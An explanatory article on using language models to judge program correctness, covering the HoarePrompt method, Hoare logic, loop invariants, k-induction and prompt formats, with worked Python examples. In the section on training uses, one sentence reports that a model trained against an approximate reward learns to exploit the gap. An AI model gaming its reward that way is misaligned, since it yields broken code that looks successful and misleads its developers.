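# Can Language Models Judge Program Correctness from Annotated Execution States?

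## What is a model asked to judge when it judges a program?

A program is correct when it does what somebody required of it. Programmers mostly check this by running the program on examples, and occasionally by proving a theorem about it. They can also use a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They give the model a description of the job and the program's code, and the model reads the code, without running it, and judges whether the program does the job.

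*HoarePrompt* (Bouras, Dai and colleagues, 2026) writes this task as a function f(R, P) → {Correct, Incorrect}, where R is the requirement, a description in ordinary language of what the program must do, and P is the program. The model that decides is the judge, and its answer is the verdict. The method first adds comments to the code that describe what is true of the variables at chosen points, which are meant to help the judge. The idea comes from Hoare logic, Tony Hoare's 1969 system for proving facts about programs.

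Code review is the most familiar use for such a judge. Jin and Chen (2026) point out in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* that many real reviews lack thorough tests or a formal specification, so the reviewer must rely on only the requirement and the code.

A verdict can also guide a model that is still writing a program. Bouras and colleagues tried this on 100 competition problems with GPT-4.1, a 2025 model. It solved 47% of them when verdicts from their method guided its revisions, 42% when tests written by a language model did, and 37% in a single attempt. With the weaker Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 33%, 29% and 30%. Verdicts did better than tests with both models, but a gap of four or five problems out of 100 is weak evidence.

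The third use is training, where developers reward coding models for writing programs that work. To check whether a program works, they usually set up a sandbox for each code repository and run its tests there. Ugare and Chandra (2026), in *Agentic Code Reasoning*, want to avoid that setup. They let Claude Opus 4.5 browse a repository without running its code and had it argue in a fixed template. Its verdicts agreed with the real test results for 93% of 200 patches (proposed changes to the code). The model could also see a known correct patch and the relevant tests, which makes the task much easier than judging from a requirement alone. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) warns that when a reward only approximates what the user wanted, the model in training learns to exploit the difference. Some designs therefore limit the language model's role. In *Agentic Interpretation* (2026), fixed rules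 determine when the collected evidence is enough for a verdict.

No procedure can give the right verdict on every program. Given any program Q that prints nothing and never crashes, we can build a new program that runs Q and then prints 0. If the requirement is "print 0", the new program is correct exactly when Q finishes. A procedure that judged every program correctly could therefore solve the halting problem, which is to tell, for every program, whether it ever finishes. Alan Turing's work of 1936 rules out a general solution, but people still settle the question for particular programs every day. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (2026) tested language models on termination questions, using tasks from SV-COMP, an annual competition for verification tools.

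Because of this limit, verification tools sometimes answer "unknown". On memory-safety problems, *Natural Language based Specification and Verification* (2026) found that the tool CPAchecker made no mistakes but left 247 cases undecided, while Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 missed only 4 faulty programs but raised 354 false alarms. A judge that may answer only "correct" or "incorrect" has to guess in cases where CPAchecker would answer "unknown".

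### Three meanings of "correct"

Suppose the requirement is: "Given a non-empty list of integers, return its largest element." Here is an attempt in Python.

```python
def largest(xs):
    best = 0
    for x in xs:
        if x > best:
            best = x
    return best
```

The function comes with three tests: `[3, 1, 2]` should give 3, `[7]` should give 7, and `[4, 9, 9]` should give 9. It passes all three, and together they run every line and cover both outcomes of the `if`. But it returns 0 for `[-5, -2, -10]`, when the correct answer is −2.

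In the strictest sense, a program is correct if it meets its requirement on all valid inputs, and `largest` is incorrect because it fails on a valid input. The function also returns 0 for an empty list, but the requirement excludes empty lists, so a judge that rejects the function for that reason reaches the right verdict by a bad argument.

Passing a set of tests is a weaker standard, and `largest` meets it. Work on whole repositories often defines correctness this way. Ugare and Chandra count a patch as correct if it makes the tests for the bug fix pass and breaks none of the existing ones. They call two patches "equivalent modulo tests" when both produce the same passes and failures, a definition they chose because full equivalence is undecidable. How many wrong programs pass depends on the tests. In *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard*, Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi (2026) asked language models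 to write checking functions and validated the answers with hand-written tests that covered every branch of the underlying programs. Adding automatically generated tests exposed wrong answers that the hand-written ones had missed.

The third meaning is that the program satisfies some formal property, a condition precise enough for a machine to check. The property may have little to do with the program's purpose. Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces*, gave models C programs and asked about memory safety, overflow, termination, reachability or data races, without stating any requirement in ordinary language. One of their programs subtracts 2 from an unsigned integer until it reaches zero. If the number starts odd, it skips zero and wraps round to a huge odd value, so the program never terminates. Mistral Large 3 identified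 the wrapping but still concluded that the number must eventually reach zero.

`largest` meets the termination standard because it always finishes on a finite list. It also meets part of the requirement, that the result be at least as large as every element, since 0 is larger than −5, −2 and −10. Prasetya and colleagues call such a condition partial because it accepts every right answer but also some wrong ones. The full condition also requires the result to be in the list, and 0 is not, so `largest` fails. They show that requiring only that the result be in the list is also too weak, because a function that returns the smallest element would pass.

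A full formal condition reduces the third meaning to the first, if its writer understood the requirement. Translating a requirement into such a condition is hard to get right every time. Prasetya and colleagues tested 24 models on 40 tasks, and no model got all 40 right.

The experiments often mix these meanings. Bouras and colleagues ask the judge whether the program meets its requirement (the first meaning) but score the verdict against a programming contest's test results (the second).

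### States and Hoare triples

A program state is the values of all the variables at one point in a run. When `largest` runs on `[3, 1, 2]`, the state at the end of the loop's second pass is `xs = [3, 1, 2]`, `x = 1`, `best = 3`. A test gives the states of a single run. To cover all valid inputs, a judge needs statements about many states at once, such as "`best` is never negative when the loop ends".

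The practice of attaching such statements to programs is nearly as old as programming. *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic* (Apt and Olderog, 2019) traces it to a 1949 talk in which Turing suggested that programmers write down precise claims about their code, so that someone else could check each claim separately and conclude that the whole program is correct. In *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, Floyd (1967) attached a proposition to every connection in a program's flowchart. Hoare (1969) adapted the method to ordinary program text in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*.

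Hoare's basic unit is now the Hoare triple, which programmers write as

{P} C {Q}

In a Hoare triple {P} C {Q}, C is a piece of code, P is the precondition and Q is the postcondition. The triple is valid if, whenever P holds before C runs and C finishes, Q holds afterwards. For example, {x = 5} x := x + 5 {x = 10} is valid, where `:=` means "becomes".

Because the definition includes the words "and C finishes", a program that never finishes satisfies every postcondition, as UT Austin's *Axiomatic Semantics and Hoare Logic* explains. A guarantee that holds only if the program finishes is called partial correctness, and total correctness also requires that the program finish. Somebody who asks for the largest element of a list presumably needs the program to return an answer, so a judge has to consider termination even when all the triples are valid.

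The braces are practical because they can go between the lines of a program. Software Foundations' *Hoare Logic, Part II* calls code with assertions around each statement a "decorated program", and anyone can check such a program one statement at a time. Bouras and colleagues keep this arrangement but have a language model write the assertions in ordinary language.

### Working forward through a program

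Many postconditions fit the same code. Lecture notes from CMU use the triple {x = 5} x := x * 2 {x > 0}, which is valid but vague. The postcondition "x is between 5 and 20" is stronger because it implies x > 0 and rules out more states. The strongest is x = 10. In general, the strongest postcondition, written sp(P, C), is the most precise statement of what holds after C, given that P held before. A triple {P} C {Q} is valid exactly when sp(P, C) implies Q.

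For code without loops, three rules are enough to compute it.

- **Assignment.** After x := e, some old value x0 satisfied the precondition, and x equals e computed with x0. In symbols, sp(P, x := e) = ∃x0 (P[x ↦ x0] ∧ x = e[x ↦ x0]), where P[x ↦ x0] is P with x0 written in place of x.
- **Sequence.** sp(P, S1; S2) = sp(sp(P, S1), S2). The result of the first statement becomes the precondition of the second.
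- **Branch.** sp(P, if b then S1 else S2) = sp(P ∧ b, S1) ∨ sp(P ∧ ¬b, S2). Each side starts with what the test has established, and either result may hold at the end.

The assignment rule is Floyd's. *Gradual Exact Logic* (2024) also uses it and proves that the strongest postcondition implies every other postcondition that Hoare's rules can establish.

For example, a three-line program might subtract 10 from a ticket price x, keep the price from going below zero, and charge for two tickets.

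```
x := x - 10
if x < 0 then x := 0
y := 2 * x
```

Prices are whole numbers and the cheapest ticket costs 4, so the precondition is x ≥ 4.

After line 1, x = x0 − 10, where x0 is the old price and x0 ≥ 4. Since x0 = x + 10, we have x + 10 ≥ 4, or x ≥ −6.

Line 2 splits the states into two cases. If x is between −6 and −1, the program sets it to 0. Otherwise x is already at least 0 and stays unchanged. Combining the two cases gives "x = 0 or x ≥ 0", which is just x ≥ 0.

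Line 3 changes only y, so the program ends with x ≥ 0 and y = 2x. We can assert anything that follows from this, such as that the total is never negative. It does not follow that the total is at least 1, and a ticket costing 4 is a counterexample.

The HoarePrompt paper gives a shorter assignment rule, sp(Pre, x := e) = Pre[x ↦ e], which is wrong if read as plain substitution. Line 1 would turn x ≥ 4 into x − 10 ≥ 4, or x ≥ 14, although a ticket costing 4 leaves x at −6. The branch on line 2 would then look unreachable. The condition does not mention y, so line 3 would leave it unchanged and the fact that y = 2x would be lost. Course notes from the University of Washington list this substitution as a common mistake.

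Substitution does work in the other direction, from postcondition to precondition, which is how Hoare's own axiom uses it. If x ≥ −6 must hold after x := x − 10, replacing x with x − 10 in that condition gives the precondition x ≥ 4. The error doesn't affect the HoarePrompt experiments, because a language model writes the postconditions and no part of the system evaluates the formula.

### Why loops need an invariant

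The forward method has a rule for loops as well, but it refers to itself:

sp(P, while b do S) = (P ∧ ¬b) ∨ sp(sp(P ∧ b, S), while b do S)

The loop either stops at once or makes one pass, and then the same question comes up again. Software Foundations illustrates this problem with a loop that starts with x = m and y = n and subtracts 1 from each variable until x is 0.

```
while x ≠ 0 do
    y := y - 1
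    x := x - 1
```

Applying the rule repeatedly gives "m = 0 and y = n, or m = 1 and y = n − 1, or m = 2 and y = n − 2", and so on without end. A person sees the pattern and writes y = n − m. The rule never produces that formula, because each application covers only one more pass through the loop.

Hoare's solution is the loop invariant, a statement that holds before the loop and still holds after every pass. If I is an invariant and the loop ends, then I holds and the loop's test is false. To be useful, I must imply the postcondition when combined with the false test. Here are three candidate invariants for the subtraction loop, which should end with y = n − m.

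| Candidate | Holds at the start? | Survives a pass? | Gives the goal when x = 0? |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | yes | yes | no |
| y = n − m | no | no | yes |
| y − x = n − m | yes | yes | yes |

The first candidate is too weak to be useful. The second describes only the end of the loop. The third works because x and y decrease by the same amount, so their difference stays the same.

Hoare's first worked proof had the same structure. His program divides x by y through repeated subtraction, keeping a quotient q and a remainder r, and its invariant is x = r + y·q. Apt and Olderog single out the discovery of this equation as essential to the proof. The proof also holds when y is 0 and the program subtracts zero forever, because partial correctness doesn't require a program to terminate. Software can apply the other rules mechanically, but UT Austin notes that it usually needs someone to supply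 the invariant.

The effort is worthwhile for `largest`, where one loop invariant is "best is the largest of 0 and the elements seen so far". When the loop ends, best is therefore the largest of 0 and all the elements. A reader who compares this with the requirement can notice the stray 0 without first thinking of a list of negative numbers. Ideally, a comment after the loop would expose the error in the same way, if a language model can write it accurately.

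### Two kinds of wrong verdict

A judge can call a faulty program correct, which is a false acceptance, or call a correct program faulty, which is a false rejection. In code review, a false acceptance lets a bug through, while a false rejection sends a developer looking for a bug that does not exist. In training, a false acceptance rewards broken code. Summary scores such as the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) combine both errors into one number, so it helps to see the two error rates separately.

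Papers on this subject use "false negative" for opposite errors. The term means a correct program that the judge rejected if correct programs count as positives, and a bug that the judge missed if bugs do.

| Source | What "false negative" means there | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Bouras and colleagues | a correct program judged incorrect | false rejection |
| Jin and Chen | a correct program judged not to meet its requirement | false rejection |
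| Prasetya and colleagues | a correct output that a model-written condition marks as wrong | false rejection |
| Bayer and colleagues | a violated property that the model reports as holding | false acceptance |
| *Natural Language based Specification and Verification* | a memory-safety bug that the model misses | false acceptance |

Jin and Chen report a false negative rate of 35.9% for GPT-4o on MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks, when the model had to answer only yes or no. They count a false negative when the model rejects a correct program, so GPT-4o rejected more than a third of the correct programs. It accepted only 3.7% of the faulty ones. Under the definition Bayer and colleagues use, the same false negative rate would mean that GPT-4o missed more than a third of the bugs.

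## How are execution states described and added to the code?

The assertions in a Hoare triple do not have to be formulas. Bouras and colleagues wrote this one about a line of Python that splits a name at its spaces and keeps the first piece:

{x is a full name} x = x.split()[0] {x is a first name}

This is called a natural Hoare triple. It uses the same kind of language as a requirement, so a judge can compare the two directly, and nobody has to define "first name" in logic. But it is less precise than a formula. Hungarians put the family name first, so for "Nagy Anna" the code keeps the family name "Nagy" instead of the first name, and the triple is false.

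People wrote such triples by hand before HoarePrompt existed. In *Natural Language Annotations for Reasoning about Program Semantics*, Zocca (2023) had programmers annotate short Python functions from a collection of programming puzzles. For the expression `c.isdigit()`, the precondition is that `c` is a character, and the postcondition is that the result is true if `c` contains a digit. The guidelines asked for postconditions that follow immediately from the code, and for small triples that fit inside larger ones. The work was slow, and Zocca asked whether a language model could do it instead, and suggested training one to fill in a missing precondition or postcondition. HoarePrompt uses a model without special training to fill in the postconditions.

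### From the requirement to the first description

HoarePrompt starts by having a model generate a precondition for the whole program. The precondition describes the valid inputs, based on the requirement and the function's first line. For the requirement "given N, write a function that finds the Nth Fibonacci number" and the line `def func(num)`, the precondition is that `num` is a non-negative integer.

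Every later description builds on the precondition. For `largest`, the precondition should specify that the list is non-empty. Otherwise, the later comments will also cover the empty list, which the requirement excludes.

### Passing descriptions through the code

The model then works through the program from top to bottom. At each step, it receives a precondition and a piece of code and writes a sentence stating the postcondition, which Bouras and colleagues call the natural strongest postcondition. That sentence becomes the precondition of the next piece.

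In their notation, SP(Post | Pre, C) is the probability that the model writes the sentence Post after reading the precondition Pre and the code C. HoarePrompt draws a sample from this distribution, so two runs on the same program can produce different comments. Bouras and colleagues also define what an ideal model would write. Let ⟦S⟧ be the set of program states that a person would take the sentence S to describe. The model should choose a sentence for which

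⟦Post⟧ = sp(⟦Pre⟧, C)

so that the sentence describes exactly the states that the strongest postcondition allows. In the earlier example of doubling a variable that holds 5, "x is 10" meets this standard and "x is positive" does not. A developer could train a model towards this goal. Bouras and colleagues did not have the budget, so they wrote prompts with worked examples and adjusted them after reading the model's output on a separate pilot set.

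For a simple statement such as an assignment, HoarePrompt prompts the model to act as a "program executor". The model must keep every fact that still holds, update whatever changed, and use exact values where it has them. In one worked example, n is either 3 or 5 and the code is `m = n + 1`. The answer given in the example is that n is 3 or 5 and m is 4 or 6. This is true, but it is not the strongest postcondition because it allows n = 3 with m = 6. Adding "m is n + 1" would rule that out. To save queries, HoarePrompt can also give the model several simple statements at once and ask for their combined effect.

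For an `if` statement, the model adds the condition to the precondition to describe the state at the start of the first branch, and adds the opposite condition for the `else` branch. It then describes the state at the end of each branch and merges the two descriptions in response to a separate prompt. In the earlier ticket program, "x is 0" and "x is at least 0" would merge into "x is at least 0".

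Merging can lose facts, even in one of the prompt's own examples. In it, y starts at 0 and the code changes it only if x is positive, setting y to 2x if x is greater than 10 and to x + 5 otherwise. The merged description covers x above 10 and x between 0 and 10, but omits x = 10, for which y becomes 15. It also drops the fact that y stays 0 when x is not positive.

Branches that end in `return` raise another difficulty, because runs that take them never reach the next line. If a function returns early when a string has fewer than three characters, the precondition for the next line should be that the string has at least three. A worked example in the merging prompt instead describes the function as returning `None` if the string is shorter than three characters. This is accurate, but the reader has to infer that the string has at least three characters in the runs that continue.

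Returns and prints have separate prompts, since a verdict often depends on them. The model must replace variable names with what the variables hold, so `return count` might become "the program returns the number of integers greater than 1 in the list". Such descriptions are easy to compare with a requirement, but they can state what the programmer probably intended instead of what the code computes. One worked example prints a variable called `area`, computed by adding up a term for each pair of consecutive points and halving the absolute value. In the sample answer, the program prints the area of the polygon. But unless the list repeats its first point at the end, the sum has no term for the edge that closes the polygon. For a square with corners (1, 1), (2, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 2), the program would print 1.5, while the area is 1.

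### Input, iterators and exceptions

A program's behaviour can depend on input it has not yet read, as well as on its variables. Contest programs usually read their data from standard input, a stream of text, and each read uses up part of the stream. HoarePrompt's precondition therefore lists what the stream contains and in what order. Suppose the stream contains an integer n and then a line of n integers. After `n = int(input())`, the description should list n as an integer and the line of n integers as the only remaining input. When the program has read everything, the description includes "stdin is empty". This works only for programs whose input does not depend on their own output, which excludes interactive programs.

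Python's iterators cause a similar problem. An iterator supplies the elements of a collection one at a time and stores its position internally. Bouras and colleagues found that language models tend to leave this position out, because no variable in the code holds it. HoarePrompt adds an explicit index that starts at 0, and it treats the head of a `for` loop as if the programmer had written this:

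```python
try:
    item = next(I_iter)
    index += 1
except StopIteration:
    break
```

The index matters when two loops share an iterator or when earlier code has already taken an element from it. If a program calls `next` once to skip a header line, its loop starts at the second line. For ordinary loops over a list or a range, HoarePrompt does not track the index and refers directly to positions in the list.

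HoarePrompt handles exceptions more crudely than any other construct. The model describes the normal path through a `try` block in the usual way. But an exception can occur partway through the block, when only some variables have changed, and HoarePrompt does not work out which ones. It discards the prior state and starts each `except` block from the sentence "variables may take arbitrary values".

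```python
count = 0
try:
    value = int(text)
    count = 1
except ValueError:
    value = -1
```

If `text` is not a number here, the program ends with `count` equal to 0 and `value` equal to −1, but the description of the `except` block can include only the value of `value`. Making no assumptions is safe because it excludes no state that can occur, but it loses useful information. The prompt that merges the `try` and `except` descriptions repeats the original precondition and code, so the model may recover the missing fact.

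### Three passes through a loop

As the subtraction loop showed, the exact forward rule for a loop can go on forever. The simplest alternative is to show a model the whole loop and ask for the final state. Bouras and colleagues tried this with Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, on a loop that updates `min_diff` by comparing every element of a list with the first one. The model wrongly described `min_diff` as the smallest difference between two consecutive elements. For the list `[1, 5, 6]`, the loop gives 4, but the model's description gives 1.

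HoarePrompt instead unrolls the loop. The model first works out what must hold for the loop to start, and describes the state after one pass. It repeats this for a second and third pass, each time starting from the state it has just described. The model then describes the state after the loop has finished, using a prompt that contains the state before the loop, the loop's code and the descriptions from the three passes. Bouras and colleagues call this few-shot-driven k-induction. "Few-shot" means that the prompt includes a few examples for the model to generalise from, which here come from the loop it is describing.

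Qwen2.5-72B described `min_diff` correctly with three loop passes but repeated its mistake with one. A plausible reason is that, if the loop begins at the second element, the first pass compares the second element with the first, and those two are also consecutive. Comparing each element with the first differs from comparing consecutive elements only from the second pass on. In a pilot test, three passes also gave better verdicts than one or five.

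The examples from the three passes contain conditions that the final description must drop. In a loop over `range(n)`, the first pass happens only if n is greater than 0, the second only if n is greater than 1, and the third only if n is greater than 2, so the description after three passes includes the condition that n is at least 3. But the description of the state after the whole loop must also cover runs where n is 0, 1 or 2. The prompt states that the examples include these conditions, and the model has to remove them itself.

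When loops are nested, the model has to unroll the inner loop on each pass through the outer one, for a total of nine passes through the inner loop's body. This is one reason the method takes a lot of computation.

### What real k-induction proves

The original k-induction comes from model checking, a family of automatic methods for checking a property against everything a system can do. It starts with a property P that somebody wants to establish. If sᵢ is the state after i passes through a loop, there are two things to check:

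1. P(s₀), P(s₁), …, P(sₖ₋₁) are all true.
2. For every n ≥ 0, if P(sₙ), …, P(sₙ₊ₖ₋₁) are all true, then P(sₙ₊ₖ) is true.

With k = 1, these are the usual conditions for a loop invariant. A larger k helps when one state does not contain enough information. Consider a loop that swaps x and y on every pass, where both start at 1, and let P be "x = 1". If we know only that x is 1 now, we cannot tell what it will be after the next pass, because y might be 5. With k = 2, we may assume that x is 1 in two consecutive states. Two swaps restore the original x, so x is 1 in the next state too. This argument works for every n, so x stays 1 throughout the loop.

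HoarePrompt has no equivalent of the second check, the inductive step. After describing three passes through the loop, the model writes a description of the whole loop. No part of the system proves that this description still holds after another pass, or tests it against the three passes already described.

It is easy to write a loop whose first three passes are misleading. Here a shop charges full price for the first three items and half price for the rest:

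```python
total = 0
for i in range(len(prices)):
    if i < 3:
        total += prices[i]
    else:
        total += prices[i] // 2
```

After each of the first three passes, `total` is the sum of the prices so far. A model that only continued this pattern would write that `total` ends up as the sum of all the prices, which is generally wrong for four or more items. The model is also given the loop's code and may well account for the `else` branch, but if it doesn't, no other step will catch the mistake.

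Formal tools that unroll loops have the same limitation, but the limit is explicit. *Practice*, a University of Washington course lesson, describes a tool that checks every path up to k passes. Each counterexample it finds is real, but its results don't cover what happens after k passes. Setting k = 5 covers every path if the program can never make more than five passes, but no finite k is enough if the number of passes has no limit.

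A language model's guesses can still contribute to a real proof. In *Leveraging LLMs for Program Verification* (2024), a tool called Loopy prompts a model for possible parts of a C program's loop invariant. The Houdini algorithm then uses a formal checker to discard wrong guesses until the remaining ones form a valid invariant. For the subtraction loop, Houdini would keep y − x = n − m and discard y = n, which is no longer true after one pass. The model doesn't have to get the whole invariant right in one attempt, but its guesses must be formulas the checker can read.

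### The comment that exposes a bug

HoarePrompt shows the judge only some of the descriptions it writes. It inserts comments after top-level `if` statements, loops and `try` blocks, and adds descriptions of the values the program returns or prints. It uses the other descriptions only to work out later ones. In a pilot test, inserting every description helped the judge less than inserting only this selection.

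In the main example from Bouras and colleagues, a program must find the maximum product of any sublist of a list of integers, where a sublist is a run of neighbouring elements. The program attempts a version of Kadane's algorithm, a fast method that programmers normally use for sums. Debian's *maximum_subarray.mlw*, a formally annotated program for the verification tool Why3, tracks the best sum so far and the best sum ending at the current point. A version for products must also track the smallest product, because multiplying by a negative number can turn the smallest product into the largest.

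The line that updates `best_so_far` should be inside the loop, but an indentation error puts it after the loop, so it runs only once. The code below is reconstructed from the published description of the bug. The comment after the first `if` is original, and the other comments are also reconstructed.

```python
def max_product(xs):
    if not xs:
        return float('-inf')
        # returns negative infinity
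    # xs is a list of integers, and xs is not empty
    best_so_far = xs[0]
    high = xs[0]
    low = xs[0]
    for x in xs[1:]:
        options = (x, high * x, low * x)
        high = max(options)
        low = min(options)
    # high is the largest product of any sublist that ends
    # at the last element of xs; low is the smallest such
    # product; best_so_far is still the first element
    best_so_far = max(best_so_far, high)
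    return best_so_far
    # returns the first element or the largest product of
    # any sublist ending at the last element, whichever
    # is larger
```

To write the comment after the loop, the model would first describe three passes. After the first pass, `high` is the largest product of a sublist that ends at the second element. After the second and third passes, the same is true for the third and fourth elements, respectively. `best_so_far` equals the first element throughout. The model would then generalise from these descriptions to write the comment in the code.

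That comment shows the bug. The requirement is to find the best product of *any* sublist, but when the loop ends, `high` covers only sublists that end at the last element, and `best_so_far` has not changed. For `[2, 3, 0]`, the program returns 2, although the sublist `[2, 3]` has the product 6. The comment after the first `if` is true but does not describe this error. The comment on the final `return` repeats the problem and is even easier to compare with the requirement.

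Part of the benefit may come from describing each block of code in isolation, an explanation that Bouras and colleagues give. The prompts for this step contain the precondition and the code but not the requirement, so the model has less reason to assume that the loop does what it should. Variable names still hint at the intended behavior, and a model that trusted the name `best_so_far` could write a comment that hides the bug. With the comments, Qwen2.5-72B found the bug in 85% of its answers at the lowest randomness setting, up from 35% without them.

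A formal proof depends on the same distinction. The University of Toronto's *maximum product segment*, an exercise with a worked solution, uses variables p, c and d. After the program has handled the first k elements of the list L, its loop invariant says:

- p is the maximum of ∏ L[i..j] over all 0 ≤ i ≤ j ≤ k
- c is the maximum of ∏ L[i..k] over all 0 ≤ i ≤ k
- d is the minimum of ∏ L[i..k] over all 0 ≤ i ≤ k

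Here L[i..j] is the part of the list from position i up to, but not including, position j, and ∏ multiplies its elements. On each pass, the program updates c and d, then replaces p with c if c is larger. Moving the update of p out of the loop would break the first line of the invariant but not the other two. The University of Toronto version also allows an empty sublist, whose product is 1, so its answer for `[-3]` would be 1, while `max_product` returns −3.

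### One run or all runs

A trace shows the same bug in a different way. These are the states when `max_product` runs on `[2, 3, 0]`:

| Point in the run | x | high | low | best_so_far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | – | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| After pass 1 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| After pass 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| After the final update | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The right answer, 6, appears after the first pass, but the program overwrites it before saving it. Every value in the table is certain because it comes from an actual run. But this trace reveals the bug only because the input ends in 0. For `[2, 3]`, the program correctly returns 6, and its trace shows nothing wrong. The program is right for every non-empty list of positive integers, because the whole list then has the largest product. Finding the bug with traces therefore requires an input that triggers it.

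Earlier work on helping language models read code relied mostly on traces. Bouras and colleagues cite NExT, a 2024 method that adds traces from actual runs to a program to help a model debug it. HoarePrompt, by contrast, needs no test input and never runs the program. Its comment after the loop applies to `[2, 3]`, `[2, 3, 0]` and every other non-empty list, but unlike a correctly recorded trace, the comment could be false.

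A symbolic trace combines some advantages of both. The University of Washington lesson *Theory* discusses a tool that runs an absolute-value function on an unknown number x₀. On one path, x₀ is less than 0 and the function returns −x₀. That record covers every negative input, and the tool computes it by fixed rules. But the tool needs a separate record for each path, and every additional `if` can double the number of paths. HoarePrompt avoids this by merging the branches into one description, which risks losing facts.

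### Checking the comments

Somebody who doubts a formal assertion can check it. Software Foundations annotates a program that swaps two numbers without using a third variable:

```
{X = m and Y = n}
X := X + Y
{X - (X - Y) = n and X - Y = m}
Y := X - Y
{X - Y = n and Y = m}
X := X - Y
{X = n and Y = m}
```

The check for the last assignment replaces X with X − Y in the final assertion. This gives "X − Y = n and Y = m", which matches the assertion above that line. The second assignment passes the same test. For the first assignment, the substitution gives "(X + Y) − ((X + Y) − Y) = n and (X + Y) − Y = m", which simplifies to "Y = n and X = m", the precondition. Software Foundations notes that the only part of the check that is not purely mechanical is showing that one assertion implies another, as in this simplification. If the programmer had written "X = m" in the last line by mistake, the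 check would fail.

A HoarePrompt comment at the end of this program might read "X and Y have exchanged their original values". This comment is true, and clearer to most people than the formulas. But no rule can use it to compute the sentence that belongs above the line `X := X - Y`. The standard for a good description, ⟦Post⟧ = sp(⟦Pre⟧, C), doesn't help either, because it depends on how a person would understand the words. A second language model could review each comment, but it could make mistakes too.

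Bouras and colleagues describe HoarePrompt's output as a structured informal proof with no formal guarantee of correctness. The judge therefore receives false comments along with true ones, and can use only the code and the requirement to tell them apart.

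## What is the model told, and how must it answer?

The prompt contains the program, the requirement, a few instructions and a template for the answer. Changing any of these can change the model's verdict. Bouras and colleagues compare three prompts for single-function programs.

| | Plain | Step-by-step | Annotated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for the verdict | the problem description | the problem description | the problem description and "the execution states of the program provided as comments" |
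| Inputs | assume valid inputs | assume valid inputs | assume valid inputs |
| Reasoning | no request | "step by step", before the verdict | before the verdict |
| Last line of the template | Correctness: True or False | Correctness: True or False | Correctness: True or False |

The instruction to assume valid inputs narrows what counts as a bug. If a contest problem promises that n is between 1 and 100, a program that crashes when n is 0 is still correct. Contest programs rarely check their input, so without this instruction a cautious judge could find a reason to reject almost all of them. In a web server, where strangers can send anything, a missing input check may be the most serious bug, and a judge given the same instruction would ignore it. None of the prompts specifies whether a program that produces the right output too slowly is correct.

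The annotated prompt calls the comments "execution states". Programmers would normally use that phrase for values recorded during a run, but these comments are a language model's inferences. Taken literally, the phrase gives the judge a reason to accept a comment even when it conflicts with the code. The prompt would be more accurate if it told the judge that a language model wrote the comments and that some may be wrong.

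The wording also makes the comparison between prompts less clean. The annotated prompt differs from the step-by-step one in the comments, in the phrase that introduces them and in the missing words "step by step". The comments probably matter most, but a stricter control would keep the annotated prompt and replace the comments with irrelevant ones. (A version for programs with several functions adds that all of them together must meet the description.)

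### Reasoning before the verdict

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. An explanation can therefore affect the verdict only if the model writes the explanation first.

On 645 contest programs, moving from the plain prompt to the step-by-step prompt had these effects:

| Judge | Correct programs accepted | Faulty programs accepted | MCC |
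|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19% → 56% | 15% → 48% | 0.055 → 0.085 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 23% → 44% | 13% → 32% | 0.137 → 0.123 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38% → 71% | 23% → 53% | 0.169 → 0.193 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67% → 73% | 51% → 51% | 0.161 → 0.157 |

When told to reason, the Qwen judges accepted far more correct programs but also far more faulty ones, and their ability to tell the two apart, measured by MCC, hardly changed. False rejections fell sharply, so that measure alone would make reasoning look like a large improvement.

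The Qwen models still wrote explanations under the plain prompt. Each produced 800,000 to 900,000 tokens over the whole test, 60 to 70% of what it produced when told to reason. Llama produced about 10,000, enough for little more than the verdict lines. These totals don't show whether Qwen's explanations came before or after the verdicts, so the plain prompt is a poor measure of how well the Qwen models judge without reasoning.

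How much reasoning helps also depends on the task. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small judges on answers to maths, science and general questions, but not on code. Thirteen of the judges could answer either with or without reasoning. On maths, 8 of the 13 did better with a one-word answer than with up to 8,192 tokens of reasoning. On general questions, 8 of the 13 did better with reasoning, and Qwen3-4B rose from 71% to 95% on a test of what pronouns refer to. The judges could see a reference answer, so checking a maths solution often meant comparing two numbers. A judge of program correctness usually has no reference answer, so I expect reasoning to matter more there, though this study did not test that.

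Many newer models reason in a hidden passage before the visible reply, which complicates the distinction between answering first and reasoning first. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, asked models whether C and C++ functions contained a security vulnerability. They required the verdict on the first line, followed by a short justification. Under that format, a model must commit to a verdict immediately unless it has hidden reasoning, which lets it think before writing the first line.

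### What structured formats cost

Software that collects thousands of verdicts needs replies in a predictable form. A common choice is JSON, a text format with named fields, such as `{"explanation": "...", "verdict": "incorrect"}`. Developers can request JSON in the prompt or enforce it through constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would break the format. Three studies from 2026 measured the effect on accuracy, all on tasks other than code.

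*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested ten models on competition maths, graduate-level science questions, logic puzzles and writing tasks, with answers either in free text or in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. On the reasoning tasks, the six models with publicly downloadable weights averaged 61.5% in free text, 57.3% when the prompt requested a format, and 55.7% when constrained decoding also enforced it. Most of the loss therefore came from the request.

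Three recent closed models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano) lost nothing on average from the request, while the older GPT-5 nano lost 5.2 points. But when constrained decoding forced GPT-5.4 nano to write XML, it lost 59 points on maths because it filled the answer field with placeholders instead of doing the calculation.

Open models recovered most of the lost accuracy when they first answered freely and then reformatted the answer in a second call. This improved accuracy significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and reduced it in 2. Hidden reasoning before a formatted reply improved accuracy in 43 comparisons and reduced it in 11.

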